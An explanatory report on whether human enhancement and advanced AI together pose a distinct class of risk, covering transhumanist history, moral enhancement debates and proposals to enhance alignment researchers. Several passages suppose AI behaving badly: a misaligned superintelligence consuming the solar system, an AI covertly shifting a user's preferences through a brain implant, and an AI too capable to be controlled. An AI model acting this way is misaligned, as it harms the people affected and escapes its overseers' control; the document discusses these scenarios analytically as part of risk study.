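# Human enhancement and advanced AI: does the combination create a distinct class of risk?

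## Human enhancement, transhumanism and what "distinct risk" means

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's capacities above what health or normal function requires. It includes attempts to improve memory, attention, strength, mood or lifespan, using methods that range from drugs to the proposed copying of a mind into a computer. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. Since the 1990s, writers have often discussed enhanced people and superhuman machines together, sometimes as rivals and sometimes as partners. This raises the question of whether the two technologies together would create a danger that neither creates alone. The answer depends on what "enhancement", "risk" and "distinct" mean.

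### Enhancement and therapy

In ordinary speech, to enhance something is to improve it, but ethicists use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives the standard sense as biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. On this definition, corticosteroids that bring an allergic person's breathing back to normal are therapy. Whether a technology counts as enhancement depends on how it is used, so the same procedure can be either. Surgery to strengthen a cyclist's ankle, for example, is treatment after an injury and enhancement when the aim is a competitive edge.

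Ethicists have distinguished treatment from enhancement in three main ways, and each has problems. Some define treatment as whatever the medical profession's standards endorse. But doctors have long redefined new problems as medical ones, so this definition sets no principled limit. Others measure a person against the functioning typical of people of the same age and sex. Vaccines are a problem for this account because they can raise resistance above the normal range, yet almost everyone counts them as medicine. A third account defines treatment by whether the patient has a diagnosed disease, so growth hormone is treatment for a patient with a deficiency and enhancement for a patient with normal levels. This is the most intuitive of the three, but people can easily define a new disease to justify an intervention.

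Some philosophers reject the line between treatment and enhancement altogether. A book review from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, discusses a definition that counts any biological or psychological change as enhancement if it improves a person's chances of a good life. The reviewer objects that this includes nutrition, sports training, academic study and all good medicine. The objection is persuasive here because a definition that includes schooling is too broad to isolate what enhancement adds to any risk. The narrower sense is more useful, although its boundary is unclear.

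Enhancements also act on particular capacities and leave the rest of the person roughly unchanged, which makes trade-offs likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but lead an airline pilot into error. It therefore matters which capacity is enhanced. Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention, reasoning or general intelligence. Strong intelligence amplification is a large rise in intelligence, around 30 to 50 IQ points. On the usual scale, where 15 points is one standard deviation, a 30-point gain would move an average person into roughly the top 2 per cent of the population, and a 50-point gain would move them far beyond that. Moral enhancement uses biological or other technical means to alter motives such as altruism or the sense of justice so that people behave better.

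### Routes to enhancement

Drugs, including those meant to improve memory, concentration or wakefulness, are the most familiar route to enhancement. They usually reach healthy people through medicine. Regulators are likely to approve a general cognitive enhancer only for patients with neurological disease, and people with ordinary age-related decline may then seek it "off-label", for a use the regulator never approved.

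In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs and tests the embryos' DNA, and the parents choose among them by genetic scores for a trait. The procedure does not change any genes, so parents can do no better than the best embryo in the batch. Germline editing changes genes in an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo, and the resulting person's descendants can inherit those changes, including any mistakes.

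A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Its medical purpose is to restore lost functions. Used as enhancement, it would give a healthy person new abilities, such as faster access to the computer's memory or calculations.

Brain emulation, or uploading, remains hypothetical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes the steps. Technicians would first scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of tissue into powerful microscopes. They would then use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If the procedure worked, the original mind would continue as software, with memory and personality intact. Transhumanists disagree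 about whether the original person would survive.

AI tools can also increase what a person is able to do, but they work from outside the body, so standard usage, which confines enhancement to changes in bodies and brains, excludes them. Transhumanists separate the two less clearly. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a critical study of the movement, describes one camp that expects machine intelligence to far surpass people and another that sees AI as a tool for extending human capacities. The exclusion is useful here because, if an AI assistant counted as enhancement, we could not ask what enhancement and AI add to each other. This section and those that follow therefore count a brain-computer interface as enhancement and the AI system connected to it as AI.

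### The founding texts of transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley (1957, reprinted 2015), in *Transhumanism*, proposed that word for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He compared humanity to someone suddenly made managing director of the business of evolution, without asking for the job or being prepared for it. His remedies were education and self-education, techniques of spiritual development, a better social environment, and a population policy that aims at "quality of people, not mere quantity". They included no implants or thinking machines. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, describes the project as an attempt at a "religion for the future". Later transhumanists kept Huxley's picture of human nature as unfinished but replaced most of his methods. His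 unprepared director is also an early image of a recurring concern in this debate, the gap between what people can do with a technology and how wisely they use it.

The technological sense dates from around 1990. In that year Max More wrote that transhumanists seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form "by means of science and technology", a definition he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. In 1992 he and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list became a meeting place for people interested in life extension, nanotechnology and AI. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998.

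Baily, Sandberg and 20 colleagues (1998) set out the movement's principles in *The Transhumanist Declaration*, one of the association's founding documents. Others later revised it, and the board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted the current eight-clause text in March 2009. It opens with the hope of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. In clause 3 the signatories accept that "humanity faces serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies", and that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of most or all of what people value. Clause 5 lists reducing existential risks among the urgent priorities, alongside improving human foresight and wisdom. Clause 7 extends moral concern to any future artificial intellects, and clause 8 favours wide personal choice over enhancement. No clause settles what should happen when one person's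 choice of enhancement raises a risk for everyone else.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) ranks his priorities. His core value is the opportunity to explore "posthuman" ways of being, those open to beings with vastly greater capacities than people now have. This requires global security, technological progress and wide access. He calls security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement", because extinction would end the project. Wide access, however, is a reason to move as fast as possible, other things being equal, because some 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. That argument is weaker if speed itself adds to the danger.

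The same essay denies that transhumanism entails technological optimism. Bostrom thinks people will need all the wisdom they can get during the transition, and he lists public debate, education, cognitive enhancement and AI among its sources. He therefore treats cognitive enhancement and AI as ways of getting the better judgement that they themselves call for. That can work only if judgement improves early enough, and whether it would is one of the main disagreements among later writers.

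### Existential risk and the first writing on AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. This definition follows Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), except that it leaves open how much of humanity's potential depends on enhancement. Bostrom's version contains a transhumanist premise, since one of his four classes of existential disaster, the "crunch", covers futures in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. A permanent halt in technology would qualify. Someone who sees no great loss in remaining human will therefore count fewer outcomes as existential disasters than Bostrom does.

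Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across most cognitive work; superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Alignment is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The idea that machines might overtake people did not begin with transhumanists. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". But much of the early work that treated this prospect as a threat to human survival came from transhumanist circles. Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, he and Pearce had founded the periodical in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, and the World Transhumanist Association published it until 2004. Its editor, Mark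 Walker (2001), announced the more neutral title in the summer of 2001.

"Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth in the paper's list of sudden extinction scenarios, which Bostrom ranked roughly by probability. In his example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is a failure of alignment because the machine pursues the task as stated and nothing else that its makers cared about. For further analysis, Bostrom referred readers to *Friendly AI 0.9* (2001) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent scholar who was working on how to program an AI that would be safe for people. Alignment alone would not rule out another scenario in the paper, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and imposes its own values on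 the world, because such a system could be perfectly aligned with its owners.

In the paper, Bostrom treats enhancement as both a danger and a remedy. In one scenario, uploads arrive before human-level AI. An uploaded person becomes smarter by running faster and adding computing power, then uses the added intelligence to design further improvements, until one upload dominates everybody else and may stop others from following. But Bostrom also lists intelligence augmentation among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks, and recommends pursuing it vigorously. He concedes in a footnote that such enhancements "can make evil persons better at pursuing their wicked ambitions" but concludes, without estimating the harms or the benefits, that on balance they still seem worth promoting.

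Not everyone in the movement welcomed this emphasis on danger. In an essay on the IEET website, the sociologist Steve Fuller called Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because it treats risk as a threat to prevent and pays too little attention to what radical change might make possible. Critics outside the movement have drawn harsher conclusions from the shared origins of transhumanism and AI risk research. Those origins explain why the two subjects so often appear together, but they have no bearing on whether the arguments are sound.

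### Three senses of "distinct"

People who disagree about whether enhancement and AI pose a distinct risk may mean different things by "distinct". This report applies its own test, which none of the authors above uses. A combined risk could be distinct because the joint danger differs from the sum of the separate contributions (an interaction effect), because it works through a mechanism that neither technology produces alone, or because the rules for each technology don't cover it.

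An interaction effect is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe over some fixed period took the following values, which are invented:

| | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without enhancement | 2% | 10% |
| With enhancement | 3% | 14% |

Enhancement alone adds 1 percentage point to the background risk of 2%, and AI alone adds 8. If the two contributions merely added up, the risk with both would be 2 + 1 + 8 = 11%. It is 14%, so 3 points are left over. In one line, the interaction is

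risk with both − risk with enhancement only − risk with AI only + risk with neither = 14 − 3 − 10 + 2 = 3 points.

The background risk goes back in at the end because both single-technology figures contain it, and subtracting both removes it twice.

The interaction can also be negative. If the risk with both technologies were 7%, the interaction would be 7 − 3 − 10 + 2 = −4 percentage points. Enhancement would then make a world with advanced AI safer, even though it is slightly harmful alone. But a negative interaction does not always mean that enhancement reduces risk. If the joint risk were 10.5%, the interaction would be −0.5 points, yet adding enhancement to AI would still raise the risk from 10% to 10.5%.

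The result also depends on whether risks are compared as ratios or in percentage points. In the table, enhancement alone multiplies the background risk by 1.5 and AI alone multiplies it by 5. Multiplying these ratios gives an expected combined risk of 2% × 1.5 × 5 = 15%, so the actual 14% is slightly *below* expectation. Percentage points are the better unit because they measure how much additional chance of catastrophe people would face. Nobody can observe all four figures, since at most one of the four worlds will ever exist, so arguments about interaction concern its sign and rough size.

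A new mechanism differs from an interaction effect, and one can look for it without any numbers. For example, an AI system might gradually shift its user's preferences by stimulating the brain through an implant. This mechanism requires both the implant, as a channel to the brain, and an AI system capable of steering it. By contrast, a group of cognitively enhanced researchers might build advanced AI sooner than others would have, before anyone has learned to align it. That could produce a large interaction effect, but the catastrophe would come from misaligned AI, a danger that exists without them. A new mechanism may also be real but add almost nothing to the total risk. Bostrom's runaway upload is a borderline case. It needs no separately built AI, so its mechanism belongs to enhancement alone, even though the outcome is a superintelligence running on a computer.

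A regulatory gap exists when each technology has a regulator but neither regulator has a duty to examine the dangers of the combination. One authority might approve an implant as safe for the patient's body while another reviews the AI model that later operates through it, and no one would examine how the two together affect the user's judgement. This gap comes from how institutions divide responsibility, so it can exist even where the interaction effect is zero, and a legislature could close it without any change in the technology. The blurred line between therapy and enhancement makes such gaps more likely, because most tools with enhancement uses will first reach the market as treatments, and their later use by healthy people may never be reviewed separately.

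## The view that enhancement gives people more power than their morality can handle

Bostrom conceded in 2002 that enhancement could make evil people more effective, but he still judged it worth promoting. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two other philosophers who favour enhancement, took this concession much further in their 2008 article *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and developed the argument in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that science is giving more and more people the means to destroy everyone else, while human motives remain suited to life in small groups. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science, so they consider it too dangerous without moral enhancement.

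### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with the claim that people can do great harm far more easily than equal good. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), a reply to criticism, Persson and Savulescu point out that any driver in a crowded city could kill several people today, whereas most people never get the chance to save that many. That chance arises only when many lives are already under threat and someone is able to remove the threat. They explain the asymmetry by comparing a life to a house of cards. Many conditions must hold for a life to continue, and removing any one of them ends it. Killing therefore takes away a person's whole future, while a rescue secures only one of the many conditions it depends on.

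The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls the claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger on Flight 253 to Detroit overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved the 290 people on board. Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions. Persson and Savulescu answer that such rescues are very rare, and that eradicating smallpox took a worldwide programme ten years, whereas a deliberate release of the virus could kill as many people much sooner. Harris shows that rescuers sometimes do as much good as killers do harm. But the rest of the argument depends only on a weaker claim than a general rule about harm and benefit: that some attacks would succeed before anyone could stop them, and would be irreversible.

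The second premise concerns motives. For most of the species' existence, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know one another, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu hypothesise that human moral psychology is still adapted to those conditions, so that people care strongly about those close to them and weakly about strangers and the distant future. They consider altruism and a sense of justice the core moral dispositions, and they argue from similarities between identical twins that both have a biological basis. If so, biomedical means could in principle strengthen both.

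Harris objects that education, law and public disapproval have already reduced racism dramatically. Persson and Savulescu suspect that anti-racism often hides a hostility that returns under pressure, as in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Yet they also cite an estimate by the psychologist Steven Pinker that supports Harris's argument. By that estimate, the wars of the twentieth century killed 100 million people, but would have killed two billion if they had killed the same proportion of people as the wars of a typical tribal society. Drugs and genetic treatments played no part in this lower death rate. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have become so powerful that one outbreak of violence could now end all life.

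The two philosophers argue that cognitive enhancement through drugs, implants or genetic changes would speed up scientific discovery and its application. They infer a greater risk that somebody will develop or misuse weapons of mass destruction, according to an account of their 2008 article by BioEdge, a bioethics news site.

Persson and Savulescu most fear "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. This is narrower than an existential catastrophe, because humanity could die out while other animals went on living well. A few states gained the power to cause Ultimate Harm with nuclear weapons in the mid-twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century "many more people, perhaps millions" will gain such power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They give no calculation for that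 number, although much of their argument depends on it.

In 2008 they concluded only that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and that cognitive enhancement makes this worse until someone finds and applies effective moral enhancement. In *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), they went further, speculating that technological development became bad all things considered once it made ultimate harm possible, and will remain so until people can handle the means of causing it responsibly.

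*Unfit for the Future* also describes a danger that doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. According to BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?*, the book warns that democracies may fail to limit climate change and that the resulting scarcity could lead to war. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) develop this broader concern, arguing that people who favour themselves and those close to them may do enormous harm to others by mistake or as a side effect of seeking small benefits. Although they had warned about cognitive enhancement, they add that it may be necessary alongside better motives, so that people can predict the consequences of their actions more accurately.

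Climate change depends on how millions of ordinary people behave on average, so a modest improvement in most of them would help. The same improvement would do less to prevent an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, because that risk depends on the worst few people.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that n people are each able to cause ultimate harm, and that each has the same small probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − p. If everyone acts independently, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one person does is therefore

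1 − (1 − p)^n.

Persson and Savulescu say only that a huge population is bound to contain some people who want to cause large-scale harm. They don't give a value for p, so the results below use an invented one of one in a million a year.

| People able to cause ultimate harm | Chance that at least one does so within a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

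At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people, then it levels off as catastrophe becomes nearly certain. Lengthening the period has the same effect as adding people, so 1,000 people over a century produce the same 9.5% risk as 100,000 people in one year.

The formula assumes that one person's action is unrelated to anyone else's, but the same war, ideology or newly published method could influence many people at once. Suppose that p is zero in nine years out of ten and rises to ten in a million in the tenth. The average is still one in a million a year. But with 10 million capable people, catastrophe is now almost certain in a dangerous year and impossible in the others, so the annual risk averages 10% instead of nearly 100%. With 1,000 people, the average stays at about 0.1%. Dependence between people's actions therefore matters most where the table shows the highest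 risks, because catastrophe becomes nearly certain within a few decades rather than within a year.

A constant p is also unrealistic, because the people who gain a dangerous ability first usually differ from those who gain it later. A thousand vetted scientists are probably less likely to misuse it than a thousand people chosen at random, so the risk could rise faster than the number of people who have it. Moral enhancement would lower p, but if the number of capable people rises from 1,000 to 10 million, p must fall by a factor of 10,000, to one in ten billion, to keep the risk at 0.1%. If a treatment made 99% of those 10 million people harmless, the remaining 100,000 would still produce a risk of 9.5%.

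The formula accounts for defence only through p, the chance that a person both attempts ultimate harm and succeeds. If new safeguards stopped 99% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the annual risk from 10 million people would fall from near certainty to 9.5%. If they stopped 99.99%, it would fall to 0.1%. Cognitive enhancement could help people who build safeguards as well as attackers, so the formula alone does not determine whether enhancement raises or lowers the total risk.

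### The cost of waiting for moral enhancement

Harris thinks enhancement would help the defenders more. Cognitively enhanced scientists might produce a vaccine in time to stop an engineered disease. They might also find ways to deflect asteroids or limit climate change, dangers that better motives alone would not remove. Harris adds that catastrophe may come from incompetence, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu agree about incompetence, but reply that they called moral enhancement necessary and never claimed it was sufficient. Their reply is consistent, but the remaining risk could be large. If only a tenth of p came from mistakes, perfect moral enhancement of 10 million capable people would still leave an annual risk of 63%.

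Harris also objects that the 2008 article would delay cognitive enhancement. He takes it to recommend waiting until moral enhancement is ready, which might take decades or never happen. Meanwhile, he argues, people would die from diseases that enhanced researchers might have cured. Persson and Savulescu deny that they recommended a pause. They had said that scientific progress was worse in one respect, and had expressly left open whether it was worse overall.

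Some of what they wrote in 2008 fits this denial less well than the rest. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Elizabeth Fenton (2010) quotes them as saying that the growth of scientific knowledge by traditional means "will be bad for us", and that faster growth through enhancement will be worse. They also compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to take part. Two of Fenton's objections count against this comparison. She argues that the gain is small only for people whose lives are already comfortable, and could be very large for people who face disease, disability or crop failure. She also argues that the comparison treats a world without enhancement as safe, when humanity may fail to stop climate change without better science.

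Fenton's main objection is that the proposal undermines itself. Making people more altruistic with genes or drugs would require much more science, and cognitive enhancement may produce that science. Slowing research keeps scientists from developing moral enhancement, while speeding it up gives malicious people better tools before moral enhancement is available. The bioethicist Vojin Rakić wrote in *The current debate* that Persson and Savulescu had largely defended themselves against Fenton but had not answered this objection. His answer was "integrated neuroenhancement", which combines cognitive and moral enhancement.

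Persson and Savulescu answer this briefly in their reply to Harris. They say that it would be incoherent for them to halt cognitive enhancement, since moral enhancement may depend on it, and that society should direct some of the faster research towards moral enhancement. This removes the contradiction but leaves the problem of timing. They admit that finding and applying techniques of moral enhancement will take time, "quite possibly too much time". If cognitive enhancement works first, the dangerous period begins before the remedy arrives, even if some research is directed towards moral enhancement.

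### Whether better thinking already means better conduct

The problem of timing would disappear if cognitive enhancement made people better by itself. Harris holds that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. Racial prejudice, for example, usually rests on false beliefs that education and clear reasoning can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but they point to weakness of will, the failure to do what one believes one should. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at acting on what they know to be right. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) gives the example of someone who believes they ought to help the global poor but feels too little sympathy to resist spending the money on themselves. More knowledge would not help, because this person already has the correct belief.

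They add that sympathy also needs good judgement, since people tend to respond to the suffering in front of them and neglect what is far away. They define moral enhancement as a greater capacity to feel sympathy when there is reason to feel it. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) responds by distinguishing a treatment that ensures moral improvement from one that only makes people more motivated to be moral.

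Stronger motivation carries its own risk. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017) warns that moral enhancement could worsen the threat from some kinds of malicious agent. Persson and Savulescu themselves granted in 2024 that painlessly ending all sentient life might do a great deal of good if the world were hellish enough. A person who wrongly believed that the world was already like that could, for example, become more dangerous as their compassion grew.

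Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, reject the assumption that one could promote moral enhancement while holding back cognitive enhancement. They define each kind of enhancement by its aim. Cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which involves more than collecting knowledge. One of their examples is Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he knows more facts than most people, while his relationships suffer and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. He lacks wisdom, which Carter and Gordon count as both a cognitive and a moral good. On their view, anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement in the full sense aims partly at a moral good, so cognitive enhancement is less risky than Persson and Savulescu suppose.

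This is a sound point about what people ought to aim for, but it gives little reassurance about what laboratories are likely to make. A drug that improved memory and concentration but not wisdom would fall short of Carter and Gordon's ideal, yet it could still help someone design a weapon. Carter and Gordon do not claim that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement. The danger therefore depends on how each intervention affects motives and judgement in practice, not on how enhancement is defined.

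### Compulsory or voluntary moral enhancement

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement, if it ever became safe and effective, should be compulsory. The reason is that a few untreated people are enough to cause a catastrophe, and the most dangerous people are the least likely to volunteer. In *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017), they argue more generally that people have a duty to develop and apply safe, cost-effective ways to make themselves more likely to do what they should.

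Harris takes his objection from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing right if people cannot choose to do wrong. He suggests that freedom may be more precious than life, and says that he would not want to give it up for survival.

Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma about free will. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, then moral enhancement changes some of those causes, and an enhanced person is as free as someone who is naturally kind. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a decision, then moral enhancement cannot fully determine it either, and people keep the power to do wrong. This is a good answer to the claim that a person with stronger sympathy is no longer free. It does not justify giving competent adults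 a treatment they have refused, because a free agent can still have a right to refuse.

Persson and Savulescu address the use of force more directly in a thought experiment called the "God Machine". A computer monitors every person's mental states and, whenever someone is about to commit murder, torture or rape, changes the decision within nanoseconds without the person noticing. Petty theft and tax evasion remain possible. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine restricts freedom, but they think that preventing such harm to victims justifies the restriction. They do not count it as moral enhancement, since it leaves motives unchanged. Harris asks who would regulate the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, but the machine would prevent it from ever removing certain acts from the forbidden list. Citizens would then have no way to correct a mistake in that part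 of the list. Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will build such a machine in the foreseeable future, if ever.

A compulsory programme would also need designers. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), points out that if people are morally deficient, their policies for moral enhancement will reflect those deficiencies. It would also be hasty to enhance people before anyone has worked out the principles. BioEdge reports that one American bioethicist wants the programme to be covert as well as compulsory, but secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct.

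The designers would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* stresses that people do not generally agree on what is good, virtuous or just. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* offers a minimal standard that most ethical systems could accept. Under this standard, a treatment counts as moral enhancement if it makes a person more likely to consider someone else's welfare in one situation, without making them less likely to do so in another situation or for another person. This avoids many disputes about values, but it leaves open how people should act when the interests of others conflict.

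Rakić shares Persson and Savulescu's concern about the gap between what people do and what they believe to be right, but he wants moral enhancement to be voluntary. A voluntary programme could help with climate change and other harms that depend on average behaviour. It would probably achieve much less against a malicious few. If 10 million people are capable of a catastrophic act, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of committing one in a given year, the expected number is ten a year. If moral enhancement made every volunteer harmless, but the people who declined had accounted for a twentieth of those expected acts, the expected number would still be 0.5 a year, which gives a 39% chance of at least one each year. Compulsion would reduce this risk only as far as the authorities could find the people who tried to avoid treatment.

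Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a way to avoid compulsion and solve the problem of timing. In the first stage, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive new cognitive enhancers, under regulation and after psychological screening. The second stage would begin only if their work produced a safe and effective treatment. Anyone could then choose moral enhancement, and those who did would become eligible for cognitive enhancement, which would give ambitious people a reason to volunteer.

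The authors acknowledge that one of the selected researchers could be malicious, but reply that a person bent on mass destruction is much less likely to turn up in a small, screened group than in the whole population. In the formula's terms, both n and p would be low. They also concede that the enhancers could leak to the public during the first stage, but judge this risk smaller than that of having no moral enhancement at all. They give no estimate of either risk. The plan is still the most workable in this debate, because it specifies who should receive which enhancement first. However, it depends on control of the supply, since people who can get the same abilities elsewhere could avoid the condition in the second stage.

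### If AI supplies the expertise

In Persson and Savulescu's 2008 argument, cognitive enhancement speeds up the science behind dangerous technologies and helps more people to use them. A sufficiently capable and widely available AI system could do both for unenhanced people. When Persson and Savulescu mentioned AI in 2011, they listed its deployment among the possible means of destruction but did not discuss it as a replacement for enhanced intelligence.

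Replacing enhancement with AI in the argument strengthens the general claim that people's power is growing faster than their morality. The premises about harm and motives stay the same, but the number of people capable of causing such harm could rise much faster. A clinic treats patients one at a time, and a child born after embryo selection takes about twenty years to grow up, whereas a developer can give millions of people access to a new AI system within days. How much current systems help a novice is a separate, empirical question.

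The warning about cognitive enhancement becomes weaker, though by how much depends on how AI and human ability combine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could cause ultimate harm without either technology. Enhancement alone raises the number to 2,000, and AI alone raises it to 10,000. The table keeps p at one in a million a year. In the first row, AI gives every user the same expertise, so enhancement adds nobody. In the second, AI multiplies what its user can already do, so enhancement still doubles the number. The last column gives the interaction effect.

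| | Neither | Enhancement only | AI only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human skill | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% (10,000 people) | −0.1 points |
| AI multiplies human skill | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% (20,000 people) | +0.9 points |

In a world with AI, enhancement leaves the risk unchanged in the first row but doubles it in the second. The second row probably describes systems whose users must still ask the right questions, notice errors and carry out difficult practical work. As AI systems take over more of those tasks, the first row becomes more accurate. Persson and Savulescu's argument is therefore most relevant to a combined risk while AI is powerful but skilled users still get more out of it.

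AI also changes the assumptions behind the formula. Millions of people may rely on a few AI systems, so a developer can block dangerous assistance for all its users at once, which nobody can do with enhanced brains. But when such a safeguard fails, it fails for every user at the same time, which concentrates the danger in particular periods, as in the example of one dangerous year in ten. A developer that has published its system for anyone to run cannot withdraw the copies afterwards.

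Some writers also fear that AI itself could attack people. BioEdge lists hostile artificial intelligence alongside nuclear and biological weapons among the threats that concern bioethicists in this debate. The many-actors argument is about human motives. Treatments that make people more altruistic would not directly change an AI system's goals, so the corresponding remedy for this danger is alignment.

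Recent writers have paid more attention to AI as a means of moral enhancement. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which Savulescu co-authored, discusses AI alongside psychedelic drugs and virtual reality. It considers the objection that such aids would make moral self-improvement less of an achievement, and concludes that this could succeed only against certain forms of moral enhancement. AI might also ease Fenton's dilemma by speeding up research on moral enhancement without anyone having to enhance the researchers. But the same systems could help attackers in the meantime, so the problem of timing would remain.

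Persson and Savulescu's main concern is people who know what is right and fail to do it, so an AI moral adviser would have to do more than supply correct answers. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that inspiring people to act morally improves their motivation, while merely telling them what to do does not. Even a well-designed adviser would mostly reach people who wanted to improve, and someone planning mass murder has no reason to consult it.

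*Limitations of Computational Morality* warns that such systems usually contain unstated ethical assumptions, which may guide users without their awareness. It cites evidence that more recent versions of ChatGPT tend to give utilitarian answers, which judge actions by their total consequences for welfare. If millions of people consulted the same adviser, they could all acquire the same moral error, and the adviser's developers, who have not been morally enhanced themselves, might not recognise it.

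## The view that more intelligent people would lower the risk from AI

Persson and Savulescu fear the destruction that more capable people might cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky worries more that aligning a superintelligence is too hard for today's researchers, and he thinks strong intelligence amplification might produce researchers who could do it. If he is right, the interaction effect is probably negative, because enhancement would make a world with advanced AI safer. This depends largely on whether extra intelligence would help the people trying to make AI safe more than it would help the people making it powerful.

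### Yudkowsky's proposal

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that alignment probably has a solution but that nobody is close to finding it. They think researchers at the present human level of intelligence cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. They compare these researchers to the alchemists, who kept believing that they were about to make gold. Most sciences can recover from such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them. With a superintelligence, they argue, the experiment that exposes the mistake could kill everyone.

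They therefore want enhancement to make people better at reaching correct theories from little evidence. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few empirical hints, long before clocks on satellites showed the effect he predicted. People "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able to do this more dependably. They might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. The hope is for better calibration, the match between a person's confidence and their rate of success, as much as for the ability to solve harder problems.

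Many AI researchers would prefer AI systems to do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to solve alignment when the best human researchers can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They think smarter people would be safer because humans are "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and the same basic social motives as everyone else. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people have some chance of telling which other people are actually kind.

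Persson and Savulescu would find "pre-aligned" too generous, since they think ordinary human motives make great power dangerous. But they are thinking of everyone who gains such power, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a chosen group of researchers who would be visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives. This group somewhat resembles the screened researchers in Gordon and Ragonese's plan. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people may still reasonably worry about a power grab.

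In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubts that a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another replies that the person would only need to design the AI with motives that made control unnecessary. This reply answers the objection as stated, but designing a mind's motives correctly may be no easier than controlling it. A third sees no need for enhancement, because alignment is a young field with a small budget and may only need more time and money.

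The case for enhancement depends on how hard alignment is. Enhancement would be useful but not essential if ordinary researchers could solve the problem with more time, and it would not be enough if the problem is too hard even for people slightly more intelligent than Einstein. Nobody has shown that the difficulty falls between these limits. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they recommend exploring other strategies alongside it.

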